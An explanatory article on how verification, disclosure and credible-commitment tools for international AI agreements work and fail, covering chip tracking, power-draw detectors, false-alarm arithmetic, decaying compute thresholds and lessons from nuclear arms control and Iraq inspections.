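# How verification, disclosure and credible-commitment tools for AI governance can fail or be misused

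## The tools and what they are meant to do

Verification, disclosure and credible-commitment tools for AI governance let parties that distrust each other keep agreements about artificial intelligence. The parties may be states, companies, or a company and its regulator. Verification tools let one party check whether another is keeping the rules. Disclosure tools let a party reveal a sensitive fact without revealing everything related to it. Commitment tools make breaking a promise either harmful to the party that made it or impossible. The tools range from human inspectors and written contracts to cryptography and functions inside AI chips. Researchers have proposed far more of them than anyone has built.

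### Two rivals who would both gain from restraint

Suppose two states, A and B, both train large AI models, and both fear what rushed development could bring, such as a model that helps terrorists build weapons or one that its makers cannot control. Each state would most like to race while the other holds back. Its second choice is for both to hold back, its third is for both to race, and its last is to hold back while the other races. The numbers below are arbitrary and only show this ranking, with A's number first in each pair.

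| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back too. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing in either case, and so does B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare this prisoner's dilemma to the position of states that cannot check each other and so lose deals that both would want. A cannot see inside B's data centres, so it cannot make its own restraint depend on B's. Even if B means its promise today, nothing stops it from changing its mind next year.

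### Verification

Verification means using evidence that another party cannot easily fake to establish whether that party is keeping a rule. Harack and colleagues call the party under scrutiny the Prover and the party that judges the Verifier. In a reciprocal treaty, each state is both. The Verifier can gather some evidence without the Prover's help, through satellites or spies. This can reveal large-scale activity, such as the construction of data centres and power plants, but little about what the data centres compute. To learn that, the Verifier needs the Prover's cooperation.

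Monitoring means collecting the observations on which the judgement rests. Most proposals for AI would monitor compute, meaning specialised chips and the calculations they perform, because chips are physical and far easier to control than data or algorithms. The simplest method is inspection. The *Summary* of verification mechanisms from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for halting development of the most powerful AI, describes inspectors visiting data centres to count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras, much as under the START nuclear treaties. States could begin these inspections almost at once. They could also demand logs of chip activity and re-run a sample of the logged work on machines that both sides trust.

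An attestation is a signed statement by a device about what it is or what it has run. The device holds a secret number, its private key, and uses it to compute a signature over the record. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has altered even one digit of the record. The check proves only that a holder of the private key signed the record, so an attacker who extracts the key can sign false records. MIRI warns that chipmakers did not design the protections on current chips to stop a well-funded attacker from extracting the key.

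Evaluations test what a model can do, such as how much it would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. They support verification only if the tested model is the one its owner trains or deploys. MIRI suggests running both models in a trusted execution environment, so that a Verifier could catch the substitution of a weaker model. Such an environment is a sealed part of a processor that outsiders can check and that shields its contents from the rest of the machine. Verification also depends on the quality of the tests, and MIRI judges that as of 2026 AI capabilities are outpacing the evaluators.

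*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in its full form verify compliance by itself. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices, either taps on the network between chips or sensors that measure such things as power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work.

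### Structured transparency

Verification requires a party to reveal information, so a party with secrets will hesitate. Structured transparency refers to arrangements that let someone learn an agreed fact from sensitive data and as little else as possible. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, give the secret ballot as an ancient example and the bomb-sniffing dog as a newer one, since the dog's handler can learn that a bag is safe without learning anything else about its contents.

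They divide the problem into five parts. Input privacy lets someone process information without seeing it, as a postal service carries a sealed letter. Output privacy prevents whoever receives the result from working backwards to the data. For example, a hospital can publish the average weight of newborns in a city without letting readers work out any one child's weight. Input verification gives assurance that the information comes from a trusted source, as a signature on a document does. Output verification gives assurance about how the information was processed, as when a tax auditor confirms that a company's payments to its staff followed the tax code. Flow governance determines who may change the arrangement or open it up. A safety-deposit box that needs several keys is a physical example.

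Older methods achieve some of these parts only by giving up others. A barman checking a customer's age sees the whole driving licence, because a date of birth cut out of the card would prove nothing. Trask and colleagues call this the bundling problem. Anyone who receives data can also copy and reuse it. Handing the data to a trusted overseer creates a new party who has all of it and whom someone else must oversee.

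Cryptography can ease these trade-offs. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a customer could prove that he is over eighteen without giving his date of birth. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) applies the five parts to AI, where the hope is that auditors could check information they cannot access. Similar techniques also allow confidential coordination tools, which let parties negotiate, share secrets or check each other without outsiders seeing. These include AI intermediaries that would read both sides' secrets and return only an agreed answer.

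### Commitment

Verifying that a party complies today tells others little about whether it will comply next year. A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others believe because whoever made it cannot break it or would lose by breaking it. A commitment device is whatever prevents or penalizes breaking it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the need with a driver in heavy traffic who will make room for another car only if that car is sure to move on rather than stay in the lane. The paper groups commitment devices under reputation, delegation, contracts and hardware. A state might stake its reputation, hand the decision to an agent whose instructions it cannot withdraw, sign a contract with penalties, or install a machine that acts automatically.

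The table above shows how a deposit would work. A state gains 1 point by breaking the agreement. Suppose each state leaves a deposit worth *d* with a third party, which keeps it if monitors catch a breach. If they catch a breach with probability *p*, the expected loss from cheating is *p* × *d*, so a state does better by complying when *p* × *d* > 1. Weaker verification therefore requires a larger deposit. If the monitors catch every breach, a deposit just above 1 is enough. If they catch one in four, it must exceed 4, and if they catch none, no deposit is large enough.

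A can also stake the same deposit on a threat. A announces that unless B closes a certain data centre, A will start an unlimited training run, at a cost *c* to itself. B has reason to doubt this, since A would rather avoid that cost when the time comes. But if A forfeits *d* by backing down, and *d* is larger than *c*, A prefers to go ahead, and the threat becomes believable. The same calculation made the promise believable, and deposits, contracts and self-executing programs work whether or not the other side welcomes the outcome. Dafoe and colleagues therefore warn that some capabilities for cooperation are closely related to capabilities for coercion. One possible result is a commitment race, in which each party hurries to bind itself first so that the others must adapt.

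### An agreement between A and B

Suppose A and B now sign an agreement modelled on the reference case for the United States and China in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on the lessons of nuclear arms control. Each state must declare in advance every training run above a compute threshold, which is an agreed number of chip operations, and must allow the run to be monitored. The chips produce signed records of their use. A technical secretariat, which A and B govern together, compares these records with an inventory of each state's chips and can ask for access to a site when the evidence points to a breach. The two governments agree beforehand what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences will be.

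Much of the secretariat's work is accounting. If A has *N* chips, each capable of at most *r* operations a second, they can perform at most *N* × *r* × *t* operations in *t* seconds. With invented figures of 10,000 chips, 10^15 operations a second per chip and a threshold of 10^26 operations, the chips would need about 116 days at full use to reach the threshold. The secretariat adds up the operations that the signed records account for over a given period and subtracts them from the total capacity for that period. If the remainder is below the threshold, the listed chips could not have performed a hidden run above it in that time.

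That inference holds only if the records describe the work truthfully and the inventory includes every chip. Baker and colleagues divide verification into the same two tasks. A Verifier has to confirm that declared work is what its owner claims, and that no undeclared work goes on in known or hidden data centres.

The agreement gives each state warning but does not limit what either may build. Daley considers this weaker than a cap but still useful, because it makes surprise less damaging. He argues that it would appeal to both sides only if each expects development to continue, neither believes that a small lead will turn into a lasting monopoly, and the harm from an emergency scramble to catch up outweighs what a state could gain by concealment. If a large lead would be decisive, the state in front has no reason to join, whatever monitoring technology is available.

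### Three ways of going wrong

A tool may fail at its task. For example, A might train a model on chips missing from the inventory while the secretariat reports no problems. Or a faulty record might lead the secretariat to accuse B of a training run that never took place.

A tool may also work as intended and have a harmful side effect. Even if every record is genuine and both states comply, B's analysts can study the sequence of A's records and learn how often A's laboratories run experiments, or how quickly A could mobilise its computing power in a crisis. This is collateral inference, which means learning something secret from data that a party handed over only to show compliance. Another side effect is lock-in, where an arrangement becomes very hard to change for a long time, perhaps even after the reasons for it have gone.

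Someone may also use a sound tool for a purpose it wasn't meant for. Baker and colleagues point out that better lie detection would make interviews with laboratory staff more informative but could also be abused. Even a system that controls exactly who learns what still serves its designer's purposes. Trask and colleagues imagine a malevolent actor who analyses people's online activity under perfect encryption, leaks nothing, and uses what he learns to manipulate them.

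Failure and misuse need different remedies. A better sensor may catch the run that the secretariat missed, but it doesn't prevent misuse and may leak more information. Daley's central claim is that familiar problems of verification interact in AI, so that reducing one can worsen another.

### Why supporters want the tools

The case for building these tools anyway begins with how governments act without them. Baker and colleagues observed in 2025 that lawmakers in the United States and China seemed to be backing away from stricter rules on large-scale AI for fear of falling behind each other. They also note that American export controls on advanced chips restrict harmless uses across whole countries as well as the military uses they target, and that a reliable check on how a buyer uses the chips might permit the sale. Harack and colleagues cite a precedent from late in the Cold War, when new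 ways of verifying missiles widened the range of realistic deals and eventually made the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible.

Supporters of verification differ widely on its purpose. MIRI wants verification so that states can halt AI development, which it believes will most likely kill everyone if continued under current conditions. Daley would settle for verification that gives warning. They agree that preparation has to come before the political opportunity. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing concepts for verifying the nuclear test ban, and Daley thinks AI will not allow that much time.

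### What was in use at the end of 2026

The technical tools in use dealt with the identity and location of chips. Intel ran a service that supported attestation for Nvidia's H100 and B200 processors. Nvidia offered Fleet Intelligence, software that customers install on the machines holding its chips to report on inventory, faults and integrity. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors by 30 November 2026. On that day Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use the tool for audits by the US Commerce Department, and that it would check customers' sites after delivery.

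The Chip Security Act would direct the US Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that congressional leaders had cleared the act for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reported in November that site inspections, sworn company statements or a signal from the chip would each satisfy the requirement, and that the act would provide only for locating chips, not switching them off.

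The semiconductor industry's association had called the tracking requirements untested and potentially unworkable, but Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told reporters that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him that they could do the tracking. Nvidia did not confirm this, though its announcement at the end of November weakens the industry's objection. Foster also planned a stricter bill for the following year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. This check, which was only a plan in 2026, would be a hardware-enabled mechanism, a function in or around an AI chip that reports on or restricts how the chip is used.

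Rival states had much less in place. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The US Treasury secretary said its aims included shared practices for testing advanced models and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). In November the two presidents agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement after the talks included this. Without a text, neither side has an exact rule to check the other against.

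Chip tracking lets a supplier country check where its customers' chips are, but A and B would each need to check the other and find out how much computing the chips have done. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work have precedents in other fields and could start with little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the methods based on chips and attached devices until research has advanced substantially. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today but verifiable five years after a serious effort begins. They reach the second rating under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

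## When monitoring gives the wrong answer

Before the secretariat can declare that A has kept the agreement, it needs a complete list of A's chips, true records of what they did, a correct reading of the evidence and a total that leaves no room for a hidden run. Someone must then decide in time what the evidence means. Baker and colleagues note that a state intent on cheating will choose the place where detection is least likely, so the system is about as good as its weakest part. If the secretariat would notice 99% of false records but only 40% of hidden sites, A would cheat by building a hidden site, and the real detection rate would be about 40%.

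### From the chips to the verdict

Monitoring errors can begin with an incomplete inventory of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think more work could trace much of the remainder but would still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

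Satellites can find such chips if enough of them are in one place. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size. A site a tenth as large can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container. In the test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the 10,000 chips in the earlier example, which could reach the agreement's threshold in 116 days, would be right at this limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips would go undetected if its owner were actively hiding it.

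The secretariat relies on signed records for the chips on its list. Security researchers have published successful forgeries of hardware attestation, so the secretariat would also want measurements that don't depend on the chips reporting accurately.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that looks for the regular cycle of a training run in a whole facility's power draw. On simulated data, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute observations and raised false alarms in 1% of observations without a training run. Other workloads with a similar cycle can also trigger false alarms. The most effective disguise tested hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs.

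Other detectors also do well in tests until someone tries to fool them. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports that a probe measuring electrical current separated training from other work with 97% accuracy in a laboratory. Kimpson and colleagues cite another detector, which uses the chips' own readings. Its accuracy fell from 98.2% to between 43% and 87% on the hardest workloads once operators disguised them.

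Small error rates also add up when a test is repeated. Kimpson and colleagues set the false-alarm rate of their day-long test at 0.1%. If the secretariat ran such a test every day, and each day's errors were independent, a compliant site would have about a 31% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.999^365).

The totals also have a margin of error, and Baker and colleagues warn that small violations can go undetected within it. If A has 200,000 chips and the secretariat can measure their combined use only to within 5%, the uncertainty equals the output of 10,000 chips.

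### What an alarm means

Suppose the secretariat reduces all this evidence to one result per site per year, either alarm or no alarm. In a given year, 1% of sites cheat, the system detects 90% of them, and 5% of honest sites trigger an alarm. A 90% detection rate is a realistic ambition. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites the same figure as the International Atomic Energy Agency's target for detecting significant diversions of nuclear material.

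Out of 2,000 sites, 20 cheat and 1,980 are honest. The system catches 18 of the cheats and raises a false alarm at 99 honest sites, so 18 of the 117 alarms are real. The same calculation in probabilities is:

P(cheating | alarm) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

Only about 15% of alarms would therefore indicate actual cheating. Perfect detection would raise that share only to 17%, because the 99 false alarms would remain. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48%.

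The answer also depends on the assumption that 1% of sites cheat, and nobody knows the true rate. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, explains that no one can interpret a detector's score without assuming how common violations are. If A's government believes that 10% of B's sites cheat, it will calculate a 67% chance that the same alarm is correct. Two governments can therefore agree on every reading and every instrument's accuracy but still disagree about whether B is probably cheating.

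The absence of an alarm is stronger evidence about a single site than an alarm is, since only 2 of the 1,883 sites without an alarm are cheating. But the agreement binds states, and one hidden run may be enough to defeat its purpose. If each of the 20 cheating sites has an independent 10% chance of escaping detection, the secretariat has about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of catching them all.

### What each kind of error costs

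In the payoff table for A and B, each state gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If A responds to a false alarm by racing, B will race too, and each loses 2 points. If A misses a real breach, it gets 0 because it holds back while B races.

These figures imply a rule for when A should leave. Let *q* be the probability that B is cheating, given the alarm, and suppose that A can only stay or start a race that B will join. Staying gives A 3(1 − *q*) on average and racing gives 1, so A should stay while *q* is below two-thirds. If an alarm means cheating only 15% of the time, A should therefore stay. But suppose that being left behind would be a catastrophe, worth −10 instead of 0. Staying then gives 3(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, which beats 1 only while *q* is below 2/13, or about 15%. The same alarm now puts A roughly at the threshold for leaving.

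A has milder options. Baker and colleagues suggest that a Verifier with ambiguous evidence could ask for clarification, investigate further, demand more intrusive checks in a narrow area, require a pause of the chips, or impose a partial penalty. These steps make a false accusation less destructive, but 99 of the 117 sites that face them have done nothing wrong. An honest operator loses working time during a pause, and closer access can expose secrets unrelated to compliance, as inspections in Iraq did. An inspector who has just cleared many honest sites in a row may also dismiss the next alarm too quickly.

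The harm from false reassurance is harder to notice. If A trusts a clean report, it may spend less on intelligence and on defences against whatever B could build in secret, and it may keep holding back for years. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a system that cannot find hidden facilities monitors only the computing power that states choose to show.

### How a rule on compute loses its meaning

A and B fear what a model trained with 10^26 operations can do, not the operations themselves, and developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that once took 10^26 operations would take one twenty-seventh as many after three years, or about 3.7 × 10^24. The 10,000 chips would finish that run in a little over four days, and A would not have to declare it because it would be far below the threshold. A could therefore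 acquire the kind of model that the agreement was about, even if every record were genuine and the secretariat's verdict were correct.

Threefold is an old and fairly low estimate. It comes from a 2024 study of models up to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, according to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates two to six times a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about six. MIRI's own analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 found 16 to 60 times a year, but it forecasts about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews estimates from 1.1 to 300 and settles on about 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

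The table applies some of these rates to the example. The last column shows how many chips, after three years of progress, could do the original job in 116 days.

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after three years | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1/8 | 1,250 |
| 3 times | 1/27 | 370 |
| 6 times | 1/216 | 46 |
| 10 times | 1/1,000 | 10 |
| 50 times | 1/125,000 | fewer than 1 |

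The spread is so wide partly because companies often keep their training compute secret, and because models soon master the tests that researchers use to compare them over time. The lower rows also assume that small runs benefit as much as large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this: at 10^16 operations, a decade of better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 20, against an earlier estimate of 22,000 for the field. Epoch AI uses the same work to calculate a gain of about 2.2 times a year at 10^23 operations, but warns that the experiments stopped at 10^18 and the rest is extrapolation. Much of the progress may also come from better data, some of which larger models generate. A state can use that generated data only after someone has trained the larger model, so the threshold may decay faster for followers than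 for the leader.

Compute spent when a model is used weakens the rule further. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, which Daley notes can add new capabilities without a new training run. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests about as much as they would have with ten times the training compute. A threshold for training runs does not count the operations used to answer questions. The agreement could count them too, but it would then cover much of AI companies' ordinary business. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider such monitoring difficult because the Verifier would have to know about every copy of a model in use.

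Lowering the threshold every year would counter the decay but make detection harder, because satellites miss the smaller data centres that would be added. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. At a 5% false-alarm rate, extending the checks to the smaller centres would raise false alarms from at most 66 a year to at least 500.

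Baker and colleagues conclude that states probably cannot enforce a fixed limit on compute or capabilities indefinitely. They propose using verification to monitor the most advanced systems, so governments have time to build defences before the same capabilities spread. If governments needed longer, they could also restrict chip production or the large experiments that lead to better algorithms, though this would have considerable drawbacks.

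### When the right answer comes too late

A trained model is a file, so once A has copied it to other machines, A still has the model even if the data centre that produced it is closed. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, therefore ask for warnings that are early as well as reliable, meaning that a violation should be detected before the violator gains any meaningful advantage. Daley makes the same demand, because if the secretariat discovers a run only after A has trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

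Whether a warning comes in time depends on the length of the run. Suppose the chips' records arrive once a month, so a suspicious run waits 15 days on average before anyone looks at it, and that clarification and a site visit then take 30 days each. The secretariat has its answer after 75 days, soon enough to interrupt a run of 116 days. But if training becomes three times as efficient each year, after three years the same chips finish the run in four days, usually before the first records arrive. Dropping the clarification and the visit would save 60 days, but the secretariat would then have to act on alarms that are mostly false.

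Daley proposes that chips attest to their work during training. There would be a fast procedure for challenges, and consequences would increase in steps, from more inspections to the loss of market access.

### Who decides what is good enough

A and B have to decide for themselves how much of this risk to accept, because no instrument can settle that question. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem in early 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the places where the ground had shaken, and every visit would also be an opportunity to spy. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty each government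 could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

Seismology could not settle how many inspections were needed. If, to use an invented figure, the seismographs left 100 doubtful events a year and the inspectors chose among them at random, they would have a 3% chance of visiting the site of a given secret test under the Soviet offer and a 7% chance under the American demand. The choice between these two low probabilities depends on how far a small risk of exposure would deter a cheat and how much harm a missed test would do. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and the talks on a complete ban failed. Later that year they signed a treaty that did not cover underground tests.

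A dispute over muffled explosions took a similar course. A bomb that goes off inside a large enough underground cavity produces a weaker seismic signal. The effect was real, but how much it would help a cheat depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces the test would leave. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley describes how opponents of the ban could pick the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and insist that any remaining possibility of cheating ruled out a treaty. Supporters could stress how hard the trick would be and how serious the consequences of being caught would be. Both sides made technical claims, but neither side's standard for adequate verification followed from the science alone.

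Opponents of an agreement on AI could cite the million unaccounted-for chips, and supporters the 87% chance of catching a disguised run within a day. Daley expects some objections to expose real defects and others to be attempts to kill the agreement, presented as engineering requirements. He proposes joint tests against evasion methods that both sides have agreed on beforehand, with disclosed funding, independent replication and stated margins of error. He admits that this will not help if the parties distrust the panel that runs the tests.

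### The case for several checks at once

Supporters of verification propose that agreements rely on several methods at once. Wasil and colleagues compare such a combination to slices of Swiss cheese, where the solid parts of one slice cover the holes in another. Baker and colleagues apply this idea more strictly, with six layers that are each meant to be sufficient alone. If all six worked, A could no longer escape through a weakness in one layer, because the other five would still detect the violation.

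Suppose two independent checks each have the error rates of the earlier example. If the secretariat investigates whenever either one raises an alarm, it detects 99% of the cheating, but the share of honest sites under suspicion rises from 5% to almost 10%. With six such checks, that share would reach 26%. If the secretariat instead investigates only when both checks raise an alarm, the share of honest sites under suspicion falls to 0.25% and 77% of the sites it investigates are cheating, but it detects only 81% of the cheating. Extra checks therefore give the secretariat much better evidence, but it still has to choose between missing more cheating and suspecting more honest sites.

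The gain from combining checks also depends on the checks failing independently. Three checks that each detect half of all violations will together detect 87.5% if their failures are unrelated, but only 50% if they all miss the same violations. Whistleblower programmes and interviews have this problem, because a small, loyal team could defeat both.

Baker and colleagues list weaknesses in every layer. Security features inside chips depend on suppliers whom the Verifier may not trust, and states might have to replace chips that lack adequate protection. The strongest network taps need redesigned hardware around the chips. Power meters and similar sensors probably need a separate set of computers, trusted by both sides, to re-run samples of the declared work. National intelligence is hard for a third party to confirm. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective the three layers based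 on people are, so nobody can yet say whether 90% is a fair guess for them.

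## What inspection reveals besides compliance

Each extra check gives the secretariat better evidence, but it also gives A another view into B's data centres. B may refuse the inspectors even if it has kept every rule, because what they see could help A in a later arms race or war. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

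### Enough transparency, but not too much

Two rivals who both stopped arming could keep the same balance of power and save the money, yet they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman argue that the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete because a state can show that it is complying by letting its rival inspect. With enough inspectors in the right places, the rival would notice cheating at once and could respond as it would have without a deal.

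In their model, A monitors B, and B decides whether to arm. A has only its own spies and satellites to rely on unless B opens up to inspection. Inspection makes A more likely to detect an attempt to arm, but A may also learn things that would help it fight B.

A deal has to meet what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement, which means that A must detect cheating often enough for B to lose by trying it. An attempt to arm costs B an amount *k* and succeeds with probability *λ* in any one period. If it succeeds, B is better off by *G* than it would be if the deal had simply broken down. Once A finds out, B loses the benefits of the deal, which are worth up to *S*. A finds out if the attempt succeeds, since B will then use its new weapons as leverage. If the attempt fails, A still detects it with probability *τ*. Leaving out a small discount for delay, B complies if

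[*λ* + (1 − *λ*)*τ*] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

With the invented values *λ* = 0.2, *S* = 10, *G* = 40 and *k* = 1, the right side is 7 and the left side is 2 + 8*τ*, so A has to detect at least 62.5% of failed attempts. If A's spies and satellites detect only 30%, B will have to let A see more.

The security requirement is that A must not learn so much that attacking B, or racing ahead of it, becomes more attractive than keeping the deal. A can promise not to use what it learns, but nothing makes it keep that promise. Suppose B's openness becomes unsafe once A can detect more than half of attempts to cheat, but A needs to detect at least 62.5%. No deal is then possible, even though both states would prefer one. If they find an inspection method that stays safe up to a detection rate of 80%, any rate between 62.5% and 80% makes a deal possible.

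In the model, when inspections reveal nothing of military use, the upper limit disappears and a deal is always possible, however much B could gain by cheating. That result assumes monitoring costs nothing and never raises a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their conclusions, but that a higher rate makes a deal harder to sustain. This matters for AI, since 99 of the 117 alarms in the earlier example were false.

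How badly the two requirements conflict depends largely on what else is at the site. Plants that produce nuclear material are large, few and slow, so inspectors can watch them without going near much else. But a state could turn that material into weapons at any of its military bases, so verifying a ban on this would require inspectors at all of them. A government that controls its press and runs its factories through the army also has more to hide than one whose affairs are mostly public.

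### Evidence from past treaties

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships without any inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count the hulls. The same powers failed to agree on limits for armies and aircraft. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, so reliable checks required inspectors inside factories, which Britain refused to allow. Its Admiralty feared they would discover how far British stocks of war material had fallen. Britain had to hide this from France as well as from its enemies, because France might otherwise have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

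The conflict between inspection and secrecy eased during the negotiations over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of missile sites at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors could visit plants that held stealth and radar technology. In the second round, the Americans proposed access to only one production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type but not how the permitted missiles worked. Soviet leaders decided that inspections would embarrass their generals more than weaken their forces.

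Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure doesn't show how much of the arming was caused by fear of inspectors. Their documents give strong evidence that officials worried about spying, but weaker evidence that a deal would have followed without that worry. Earlier historians put more weight on domestic politics. In the Soviet case, fear of spying and domestic politics are hard to separate, because the politicians came to see inspections as safe partly because they distrusted what their own military told them.

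### Iraq

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had biological and chemical weapons and had come very close to acquiring nuclear ones. American intelligence had missed much of the nuclear programme. After the war, the United Nations set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, because only inspectors inside the country could confirm that Iraq had disarmed. For years Iraq hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one from the inspectors. The hidden work came to light only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

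During the same years, the United States was secretly helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him. According to Coe and Vaynman, who draw on a study by Gregory Koblentz, the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

The places the inspectors most needed to see were also the ones Saddam relied on to stay alive. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, so a visit would have revealed how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to such sites. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

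Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide. The strength of that inference depends on how often an innocent Iraq would also obstruct. Suppose that officials initially thought guilt and innocence equally likely, and that a guilty Iraq would obstruct a palace visit 95% of the time. If an innocent Iraq would do so only 10% of the time, obstruction raises the probability of guilt to 90%. But if an innocent Iraq that feared a coup would do so 90% of the time, the probability rises only to 51%. Some intelligence analysts suggested that Iraq was protecting the regime, but they didn't change their superiors' minds.

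A lack of evidence did not clear Iraq of suspicion either, because it had hidden weapons so well before. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. The United States invaded in 2003, and the Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country, established that there were no such weapons.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not threatened his security, Saddam would have accepted even the most intrusive ones and the war would not have happened. This assumes that the weapons were Washington's main reason for wanting him gone. They also cite the Iraq Survey Group's thorough search as proof that complete transparency was possible at modest cost. But that search took place after the regime had fallen, so it cannot show that Saddam could have allowed one and survived.

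### What AI records would tell a rival

Daley places AI between two older cases that Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have compared. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has no civilian use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons. A large cluster of AI chips is as conspicuous as a silo, but the same machines may serve a company's customers, its researchers and the army.

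The table sets out what a rival could infer from the records of such a cluster. Most of the inferences are Daley's.

| Record | What the secretariat checks | What a rival could also infer |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Total computing capacity | How quickly the state could mobilise that capacity in a crisis |
| Usage logs | Whether the operations add up | How often a laboratory runs experiments and how often its machines fail |
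| Network records | Whether many chips worked on one large run | How the laboratory organises training, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work |
| Hardware and software settings | Whether a re-run gives the same output | Whose system it is and how its engineers arranged it |

Suppose A's weekly logs show the chips at one site 30% busy for three weeks, 95% busy for the next ten, and then 30% busy again. B can guess that A trained a large model in those ten weeks. If A released each of its last two models four months after a stretch like this, B can also estimate the next release date. Daley warns that a rival could combine such records with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific publications, and store them until better AI systems can extract more. The inventory would also give B a list of targets in a war.

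Tests that leave less doubt tend to need more information from the inspected party. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much hidden computing a Verifier could rule out from electricity readings. If the Verifier has little else to go on, a lot of doubt remains. It can reduce that doubt by re-running the declared work on its own hardware, but this requires access to the work itself.

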